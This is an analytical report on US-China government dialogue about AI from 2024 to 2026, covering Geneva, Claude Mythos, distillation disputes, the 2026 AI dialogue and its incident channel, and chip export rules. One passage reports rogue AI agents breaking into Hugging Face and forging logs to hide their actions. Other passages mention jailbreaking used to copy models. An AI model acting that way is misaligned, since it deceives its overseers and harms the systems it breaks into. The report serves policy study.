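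China explicitly linked nuclear talks to US arms sales to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the sales that the United States had approved since the November meeting, including $300 million of military electronics and support in December, $300 million of spare parts for F-16 fighters in early June, and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions later that month. Congress also provided $2 billion in military financing in April. The State Department replied that tying arms control to Taiwan undermined strategic stability and increased the risk of an arms race.

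The dates suggest that Beijing did not apply the same rule to AI. Six weeks after the suspension, with the arms sales unchanged, Wang agreed to a second round of AI talks. In between, on 7 August, Chinese and American experts held an unofficial AI dialogue by video. CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024) lists a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, Cui Tiankai, and a former US Treasury secretary, Larry Summers, among the participants. Unofficial talks are weak evidence about official policy, because governments often let them continue after they stop speaking directly. Still, Beijing does not seem to have treated AI as a forbidden subject.

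The Lima statement is better evidence. It dealt with nuclear weapons, the subject closest to the consultations that China had suspended, and Xi agreed to it four months after the suspension.

A Chinese reporter asked Lin about the July decision because American officials had been complaining for weeks that China was refusing to meet. Sullivan made no such complaint about the AI talks when he took questions in Beijing in August and in Lima in November. If China had turned down dates because of Taiwan, he could easily have said so then. His silence isn't proof, since he might have wanted a smooth handover. Beijing had also promised only an "appropriate time", so it could have delayed over Taiwan without announcing anything. But that would be a guess, and the public evidence suggests it didn't.

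### The election

When Sullivan left Beijing, the American election was less than ten weeks away. The RSIS commentary had warned in May that a new Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. A Chinese delegation that came in October would have met with officials who might leave office in January.

Sullivan said in August that Chinese officials recognised elections and transitions as sensitive periods, though he would not describe their expectations. The Diplomat's *Biden, Xi Reflect on Evolutions in China-US Relations in Their Final Meeting* (2024) said of the Lima meeting that initiatives launched under a lame-duck president "have little value". A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out what the leaders had discussed, and he said he obviously had none.

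There is also evidence that American priorities changed. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), held three days before the Lima meeting, a senior official recalled that the Woodside summit had concentrated on military communication, counternarcotics and AI. The official then named law enforcement and the military as the channels the administration most wanted to keep working.

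The calendar can't be the whole story. It does not account for the summer, when Biden still had more than half a year in office. It also applied to every other channel between the two governments, and many of those carried on:

| Channel | What happened between May 2024 and January 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI dialogue | The governments agreed on a second round in August and never held it |
| Arms-control consultations | China suspended discussion of a new round in July |
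| Regional military commanders | The two sides agreed on a call in August; by November the White House reported contacts between commanders |
| Military crisis communication | A working group met in late October |
| Safety at sea | Military officers met in early November |
| Counternarcotics | China moved to arrest two groups of people under US indictment, shortly before the Lima meeting |
| Climate | Envoys were still talking in November |

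The crisis communication group met within about two weeks of the election, under the same outgoing administration, so the election did not stop officials from meeting. But it forced them to choose which meetings to hold, and they did not hold a second AI meeting. That choice was defensible, because a conversation between commanders can prevent a collision the following week, whoever wins the election. An AI dialogue that is still defining its terms may need years to produce anything, and the next president can abandon it.

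### What the UN resolutions and the nuclear statement reveal

The two governments did publicly agree on AI three times in 2024. In March the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had proposed. Camp and Bachman count 123 co-sponsors, including China. In July the United States backed a Chinese resolution on closing the gap between rich and poor countries in the use of AI, and China's ambassador to the UN publicly thanked the Americans for their positive role. The nuclear statement followed in November.

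The official on the November call credited the bilateral talks with both resolutions. This can only be partly right, since the March resolution came two months before the Geneva meeting, though contacts during the preparations for Geneva might have helped with it.

The resolutions show that chip controls and mutual suspicion did not prevent every kind of agreement. But these agreements were fairly easy to reach, because General Assembly resolutions of this sort are not binding and each government gave up little by supporting the other's text. The Americans got international support for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and the Chinese got a text about development. Neither had to show the other how it tested a model or promise to hold one back. Both resolutions also came before the July suspension and the last months of the campaign, so we can't use them to judge the effect of either.

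The nuclear statement is harder to reconcile with several of the explanations. Xi agreed to it while American chip controls were in force and the arms-control talks were suspended, eleven days after Trump had won the election. A reporter in Lima pointed out that China had recently refused to join an international text in Seoul with similar language on nuclear weapons, and asked what had changed. Sullivan replied that he couldn't speak for Beijing's decision-making.

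Unlike the second round, the statement had a deadline, because officials had been working towards a meeting of the two presidents since August and leaders need something to announce when they meet. The statement was also short and finished in advance, and it did not require China to reveal anything about its AI systems. There was no draft for the second round, where Chinese officials would have faced another day of questions about dangers on which their government had no settled view.

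### Which explanations fit

Chinese suspicion combined with low urgency best fits the whole record. It explains the cool reception in Geneva, China's willingness to support statements of principle that committed it to little, the year spent on one sentence, and the agreement to meet again without setting a date. But the American side also contributed. By the autumn Washington was focusing on military communication and drugs, and nothing in its public statements suggests that it pressed hard for a date. The election then ended the chance of a second meeting under Biden.

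The dispute over chips is difficult to separate from the suspicion, because the chip controls were one of its main causes. The controls gave China something to protest and left the United States with nothing to trade, but they did not stop the two governments from agreeing in August to meet. The mismatch between the delegations could explain what happened at Geneva, but little of what happened afterwards. Linkage to Taiwan explains what happened to the arms-control talks, but it is the weakest explanation for why there was no second meeting on AI.

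This ranking rests on public statements. The most useful evidence would be the messages the two governments exchanged about the second round after August, but nobody has published them. If the Americans proposed dates in September and October and Beijing kept putting them off, Chinese reluctance deserves most of the blame, and quiet linkage becomes more plausible. If neither side proposed a date, the cause was closer to neglect. Sullivan is best placed to say which it was, but his 2026 essay on AI diplomacy covers Geneva and Lima and omits the second round, which he had told reporters he was working towards.

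## Why did the talks stay stopped in 2025, and what restarted them?

During the transition, Jake Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue with China. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*) that the new officials were "far more laissez-faire" and did not seem particularly interested. The second round that Beijing had announced in August 2024 never reached the agenda, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety China, calls the period from Geneva to May 2026 a "two year freeze".

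Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the Geneva channel ended with the change of government because generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff ran it, instead of agencies with technical skill and authority over frontier models. That may be why the channel was easy to drop, but it doesn't explain why the new administration didn't replace it. When the administration did want talks, in 2026, it put the Treasury in charge of them, although the Treasury had never had a major role in AI policy.

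### A race to win

The Trump administration saw AI mainly as a contest. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, it wanted as much of the world's AI work as possible to be done by American models on American hardware, partly so that Washington would keep control over increasingly powerful systems. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, agencies were to promote American AI abroad and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. At the UN Security Council that September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight.

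Even in May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies found almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He told the Los Angeles Times that they saw AI as a "winner-takes-all race" that America had to win by going faster.

A government can want to win the AI race and still want to talk to its rival. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), Sullivan said that if the first country to build superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage, that would call for both heavy investment in computing power and a serious conversation with China, so that the technology did not escape both countries' control. He differed from his successors in how dangerous he thought the technology was.

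### Chips, soybeans and rare earths

The two governments talked a great deal in 2025, but about trade. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that in September they reached a framework agreement on TikTok, American farmers were losing soybean sales because the trade talks had stalled, and China's internet regulator again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips. That autumn Beijing also imposed what Sullivan called "extreme" export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for microchips and many other products.

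Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in South Korea at the end of October. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China promised to effectively eliminate its rare-earth controls, stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients to the United States and end its retaliation against American chip companies. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that in December Washington held back sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked intrusion into American telephone networks, because officials feared that sanctions would endanger the trade deal.

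When these negotiations dealt with AI, they usually treated it as a hardware issue. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, they focused on chip controls and limits on computing power for most of the year. Trump made a partial concession in December by signalling that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The Commerce Department later approved purchases by about ten Chinese companies of up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none by late May 2026. CSIS attributes this to Chinese restrictions on purchases. Fudan University blames the American conditions, which gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. The Chinese feared someone might tamper with them there. Both explanations can be right, since Beijing may have restricted purchases because of the conditions.

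China was therefore asking for access to technology on better terms and for a UN-centred system of governance. The clearest Chinese calls to revive official talks on AI risk came from people outside the government. Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for this at Davos in January 2026, and in Munich that February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Neither government has said that Beijing privately pressed Washington for a second round in 2025.

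### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but said it would not release the model to the public. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and other software. Software makers can repair only the flaws they know about, so a tool that quickly finds unknown ones is valuable to both defenders and attackers. Geopolitechs adds that Mythos seemed able to combine flaws into a working attack, which would automate part of a skilled hacker's job. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations a head start on repairs. By July it covered 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

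On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of large banks at the Treasury to warn them about Anthropic's new model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The meeting was a little less dramatic than the headlines suggested, because the bankers were already in town, as White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett says in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). But the Los Angeles Times reports that Bessent left alarmed and told colleagues the government should review future models before their release. After companies objected, the White House promised that any review would be voluntary.

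None of this required Washington to talk to Beijing, but Geopolitechs suggests two reasons it might want to. If reviews delayed American releases, Chinese companies would catch up unless they faced similar reviews. And if Washington restricted access to dangerous models while China did not, criminals and terrorists could get equivalent ones from China. Both arguments depend on Chinese developers being close behind, and by most estimates that spring they were. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought China might be six to twelve months behind Mythos, and US government testers put DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the best American ones.

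### From quiet soundings to the Beijing summit

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that before Trump's trip to Beijing, the two governments quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel. On 24 April a Treasury official said publicly that AI would be on the summit agenda, including possible coordination on safety and threats from non-state actors.

On 6 May the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were planning regular meetings. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* lists the proposed topics as models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. Bessent was leading for the Americans, and China had so far involved Liao Min, a vice finance minister. A week later, Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that Beijing had proposed a formal mechanism led by the two men, the most specific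 Chinese offer known from these months. The offer did not raise expectations much, because neither finance ministry specialises in AI.

American officials were also cautious. One told reporters on 10 May that the trip was a chance to "open up a conversation" and see whether to establish a channel (Talcott 2026, *Trump trip to China to focus on Iran, AI, and trade*).

The summit took place from 13 to 15 May. Bessent made the firmest American statement about AI in a CNBC interview, which Geopolitechs transcribed. He said "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but he did not explain what it would contain. Limiting the protocol to non-state actors made agreement easier because it left out what the two governments might do to each other.

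Trump was much vaguer. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that they were hard to discuss with a competitor. On the flight home, according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), he said that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When a reporter asked whether these would deal with biological, nuclear and cyber risks, Trump answered, "Could be, yeah."

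The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covered new boards of trade and investment, rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm goods. It did not mention AI. Two days later, on 19 May, a Chinese state television reporter asked about AI, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026).

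Beijing announced the dialogue and Washington issued no formal statement, although Bessent counted the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements. The Asia Society sees this difference as an early sign that the American government was less ready than China's. Domestic politics may also have made the White House cautious. Semafor found senators divided, though not along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported a dialogue, while Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, feared it would lead to intellectual property theft.

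### The dispute over copied models

The background to Blumenthal's fear was distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually larger and more expensive one. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A company that distills a competitor's model without permission can reproduce much of the model's ability without paying for the original research.

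On 23 April, the day before the Treasury official put AI on the summit agenda, the Financial Times reported on a White House memorandum that accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. The actors used proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), according to Stratfor's *U.S., China* (2026). The memorandum called for government agencies and AI companies to share intelligence about such campaigns, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing them.

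The accusations became more specific in June, when Kratsios said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to help build its own model, K3. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), by July the US government was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic had added to the pressure during the summit by warning in a report that distillation, gaps in export controls and computing power rented abroad could help Chinese laboratories narrow the American lead to a few months.

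Sullivan told PBS that American laboratories regard distillation as a big problem. He also said that if Chinese or American rivals can quickly follow any advance, the race is much less winner-takes-all. That undercuts one of the administration's reasons for avoiding talks, though Sullivan didn't draw this conclusion.

The dispute is mostly commercial, but part of it concerns safety. The White House memorandum said that people who copy a model through distillation deliberately remove its safeguards. Bessent said he wanted to keep powerful models without safeguards from non-state actors, so American officials had a plausible reason to put distillation on the agenda of a safety dialogue. The risk was that Chinese officials would take this as an accusation and respond with one about chips, as in Geneva.

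### Who could use Mythos

Chinese institutions had their own complaint, because they ran much of the same software that Mythos could break into but could not use Mythos to find the flaws first. In April a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access and Amodei refused. The research firm IDC China warned of a "generational gap" between Chinese and Western cyber defences.

China Books Review's *Before parity* proposed that, in return for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers check the code of an agreed list of important Chinese companies, with a cap on use of the Mythos model. This would have helped Chinese defenders without handing over the model. But the industry analyst Paul Triolo called Chinese access "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander thought it should not be on the agenda.

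In June the US government restricted foreign access much more broadly. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the government sent the company an export control order restricting foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew them. The Asia Society attributes the order to fears that foreign adversaries and non-state actors could jailbreak Fable. The Washington Examiner links it to a hacking incident connected with China. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

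The order affected allies as well as China, so it was not simply a move against Beijing, but it may still have confirmed Chinese suspicions of containment. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters before the summit that common ground is hard to find when one side sees AI as a proliferation risk and the other sees containment as an attack on a general-purpose technology. The Communist Party's main journal had just accused the West of a "systematic ecosystem blockade".

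### Preparations in the summer of 2026

Bessent said in May that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest. On 21 July Reuters reported that they would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Beijing planned to spend the next month deciding which ministries to send and wanted technical rather than political talks, according to Quartz (2026). Triolo expected the first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

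By then a second incident had added to the alarm over Mythos. In July nearly 700 rogue AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the American start-up Hugging Face and forged logs to hide their actions, according to Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. The worry in April had been that people would misuse a powerful model, but in July the agents acted without direction, which is much closer to the loss of control that Chinese officials had dismissed as academic two years earlier.

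Chen's article of 4 September also gives the fullest account of what each side wanted. The Americans hoped to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. They also planned to raise distillation and the prospect of a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Chinese officials repeatedly told their American counterparts how important the talks were, and saw them as a major result for the coming summit. They worried that the United States did not regulate its most advanced models enough. A blog affiliated with Chinese state media said that any limits on frontier AI must apply equally to both countries.

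Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue, was asking Chinese officials for their views on the American proposals. Kratsios met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina and called the conversation "great". At the same gathering, China signed the American-backed Carolina Principles, which discourage governments from writing AI-specific rules. That was an odd step to take before a dialogue on AI safety, but it showed that the two governments could agree on a text.

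Less than three weeks before the summit, the two sides had still not settled who would attend the talks or when they would be held. Beijing was considering He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade, and Ding Xuexiang, a more senior leader who coordinates technology policy. Reuters' sources expected the talks in mid-September, while a Treasury spokesperson said they "may meet in October".

### Shared danger or better relations?

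The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted the soundings. The timing and the proposed topics support their account. The administration had ignored the subject for more than a year, then put it on a summit agenda 17 days after Anthropic's announcement. The proposed topics included cyberattacks and non-state actors, which Mythos had made people worry about.

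Alternatively, AI talks may have returned because relations in general had improved. The Asia Society writes that the dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations, which explains why Bessent led it. Starting talks was also easier during the first visit to China by an American president since 2017 than it would have been during a tariff war.

But the AI dialogue had not resumed before Mythos, even though the trade truce had been in place for more than five months and Trump had relaxed chip sales. Trump had planned to visit Beijing in March, before Mythos, but postponed the trip because of the war with Iran. In February, Sullivan was still arguing on PBS that AI risk belonged near the top of the agenda for the year's summits, which suggests it wasn't there yet.

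The improvement in relations was also patchy. On 30 April Bessent and He Lifeng each complained about the other country's trade policies in a call, according to The Star's *China, US economic chiefs raise complaints in 'candid' call* (2026). Huld's *The Xi-Trump Summit* notes that the May summit did not extend the tariff truce. In late July the administration announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters, and a person familiar with the trade talks told Axios that China's "continued escalations will have consequences" (*Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, 2026). Preparations for the AI talks continued anyway, which suggests they did not depend mainly on trade relations.

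The talks probably restarted because Mythos gave the two governments a reason to discuss AI while the trade negotiations provided an occasion and negotiators. It is harder to say whether Mythos would have been enough alone. If Anthropic had announced it in October 2025, while Beijing was restricting rare earths, the governments would have had the same reason to talk, but relations between them would have been much worse.

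The vulnerability was not shared equally, because only the United States had the model and the repair programme. Bessent said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, David Lawder of Reuters reported. Some of the Chinese observers Geopolitechs describes believe instead that Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large. A lead of six to twelve months fits both views, because it was long enough for China to feel exposed and short enough for Washington to expect a Chinese equivalent of Mythos soon.

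Singer adds that Chinese research had changed what the two sides could discuss. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's. Chinese scientists were now measuring some of the same dangers, so the two sides could compare methods.

This does not explain why the talks resumed specifically in spring 2026, and the research may have influenced experts more than officials. Geopolitechs wrote in May that Chinese policymakers and companies still cared mostly about chips, content rules and copyright. But in late August China's cyberspace regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks".

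## What did Washington and Beijing set up in 2026?

In September 2026 the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI, which grew out of trade talks in New York a few days earlier. They also agreed to create an incident channel but had not yet built it.

### AI at the trade table

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. The Chinese account, in China Daily, is almost entirely about trade, but its last sentence says the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

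Four days later He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry, called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The mention of the mechanism distinguishes these talks from Geneva, which the Foreign Ministry in 2024 had called the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue. Beijing was starting a new series under different officials, and did not present New York as the second round it had announced in August 2024 but never held.

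He Yadong did not say what the teams had discussed about AI. Tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier deal reached in Kuala Lumpur filled the rest of the agenda. The best clue is Berkowitz's (2026) report, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel. Over the summer the Americans had also wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and the copying of American models. The channel was probably the part that negotiators could finish in time for the presidents to announce.

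### Two lists of outcomes

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last night, the White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list of eight outcomes followed, with AI seventh. The table compares the American wording, as The Korea Times quotes it, with Xinhua's English version of the Chinese list.

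| Subject | White House | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
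| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Change of vocabulary | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |

Apart from the names, the two texts are so similar that officials almost certainly worked from a common draft. This is a clear improvement on Geneva, where the two governments gave different accounts of the meeting. Both texts also refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments counted New York as the first.

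The difference between "by" and "in" is small. An October meeting would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese, and a meeting at the November summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen would fit both. The governments have more latitude with the word "exchange", which could mean a full day of talks between specialists or a few minutes of conversation between the presidents.

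The mention of benefits is a small gain for China. Before Geneva, American officials had described the subject as risk and safety, while the Chinese delegation also wanted to discuss economic development. In 2026 both governments gave risks and benefits equal weight. This broad purpose makes it easier to continue the dialogue when the two sides disagree about danger, but also easier to spend it on other subjects.

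Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term super intelligence, but Chinese officials continued to say "artificial intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus.

This could cause practical trouble because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people in nearly every field, while the Trump administration uses its version of the term for the whole technology, including ordinary chips and servers. Almost any failure of a computer program that uses AI could be an "SI incident" in the administration's sense, though one might never yet have happened in the researchers' sense. The people who draft the rules for the channel will have to choose a definition in both English and Chinese.

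### What changes when the Treasury leads

In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led the talks for the United States, and the Foreign Ministry led for China. The second round under Biden had no date and depended on diplomats finding "an appropriate time". Handing AI to trade negotiators in 2026 gave it a regular place on the schedule, because the trade teams were already meeting and the presidents had several summits to prepare for.

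The drawback is limited expertise, since the people who test models work elsewhere in both systems. The Chinese account of the New York talks names only He, Bessent and Greer. Specialists may also have attended, but nobody has published a list of attendees.

Before the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander listed five questions that the governments needed to answer for the dialogue to go well: who takes part, how to treat open-source models, whether China may use American models, how the talks relate to chip controls, and how to bring in other countries. The governments left all five unanswered in the September texts. A finance ministry can bargain over China's use of American models and how the talks relate to chip controls, but it has no special competence in the other three.

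China's trade officials may have less control over the dialogue than the New York meeting suggests. The list of outcomes covers the trade consultations in its fifth item and AI in a separate one. On 28 September, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about the dialogue. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he calls it integral to a relationship of "strategic stability" and repeats that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. Beijing may therefore expect the Foreign Ministry to eventually take over a dialogue that started in the trade mechanism. If so, the AI talks would be more likely to survive a dispute over tariffs. That could be tested soon, because the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

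### Trump's doubts and Bessent's agenda

Trump played down the dialogue within a day of the announcement. He told reporters that he and Xi had had "a big talk on SI", then that they "didn't spend that much time talking about it". He said that China wanted "to stop our progress" and that he did not want to "integrate" the two countries' work (CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts*). While Xi was still in Washington, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) had pointed out that American officials were discussing limits on AI with China while Trump rejected such limits in public.

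Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which aimed to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reports. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

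The speech moved the subject from handling emergencies through an incident channel to preventing them by testing models before release. But "expect" is a cautious verb, and the Americans had limited practice to share because Washington's reviews of new models were voluntary. Chinese officials had complained during the summer that the United States regulated its most advanced models too little, and they could fairly ask what happens when an American company declines a test.

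### Was there a November session?

There seems to be no public record of a separate November session, and neither government is known to have announced a date, participants or a result. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, VOA reported that the next round of talks should take place around or during APEC. On the morning of Thursday 19 November, the details of the incident channel were still "to be worked out Thursday", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

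The governments did publicise a comparable meeting. On 19 November China's Commerce Ministry said that the new Board of Trade, which the September summit had also put into operation, had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If AI specialists had also met that week, the ministry would have had good reason to mention it. The lack of a mention doesn't prove that they didn't meet, because testers who discuss how to detect a dangerous model may prefer not to publicise it.

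The promised exchange was most likely the presidents' own meeting, as the Korea Times had suggested in September. That would fit the wording of both lists, but the exchange would have been limited, because Trump and Xi met for about an hour, with Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio present, and also had to cover trade, Iran and Taiwan.

### What the leaders said about guardrails

Before the meeting on 19 November, Trump told the APEC leaders that super intelligence was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Xi then told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*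 (2026). The Chinese readout included a promise of greater cooperation on AI.

Trump went further the next day, back in Washington. He told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. On the same day Bessent described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions. This may have been one of the guardrails, or the only one. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding.

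So far, only the American side has claimed that there are "joint guardrails", as with the claim about vocabulary in September. This is still a change for Trump, who said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to protect the American lead. KJZZ links the change to a series of domestic technology outages that had just led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

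Trump's two statements can be reconciled, because "globalist" regulation would come from an international body, while an arrangement between "the two of us" would include only the United States and China. But China wants the UN to lead. Xi could accept a bilateral arrangement as an addition to UN rules, while Trump might accept one because it avoided them. The two governments could make some progress together before this difference mattered.

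### New chip restrictions in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department released new restrictions on advanced chips. The restrictions took effect on the day of the meeting (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries, which the new rule is meant to prevent.

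The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is the department's measure of computing power. Nvidia's H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, while serious work on frontier models takes many thousands.

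The limit applies to linked data centres as a group and to access through intermediaries. It can also apply to chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. Sellers must keep records of the checks a data centre makes on its customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the department had already said it would not enforce.

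The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't normally disclaim their own rules. The likely reason is a cabinet dispute, since KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China and Bessent took a harder line.

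The Treasury, which is responsible for talking to China about AI safety, also wrote the latest restriction on Chinese AI. Jake Sullivan was in roughly the same position under Biden, and the arrangement invites the same suspicion, because what Chinese officials reveal about their testing methods could help the Treasury draft its next rule.

China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Beijing did not cancel the summit or withdraw from the dialogue. Xi said only that disagreements which cannot be resolved at once "should be managed constructively". Much of the argument in Geneva had been about controls that were already eighteen months old. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen still promised more cooperation on AI, even though a new control took effect on the day of the summit.

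Beijing may still link AI safety to chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, suggests in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Chinese officials have a good tactical reason to keep Trump friendly. She thinks they blame divisions within his administration for the chip restrictions and see him as their best hope of stopping more. If she is right, the AI dialogue benefits from Xi's efforts to win Trump over and would suffer if they failed.

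Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, for the fourth time in 2026, according to Sky News Arabia. The meeting will be the first chance to see whether either government puts "joint guardrails" in writing. The two governments were already quarrelling in the run-up, this time over an American warning to companies about new Chinese regulations. Washington also complained that Beijing had not kept its promise to ease supplies of rare earths.

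### How ambitious should the dialogue be?

NPR reported that the Asian trip had produced agreements to keep talking but few concrete changes, and came close to calling it a missed chance. Others had asked for more beforehand. The day before the presidents met, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that the lack of global governance of AI was an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" for international frameworks. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the real questions are whether the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end" of the line.

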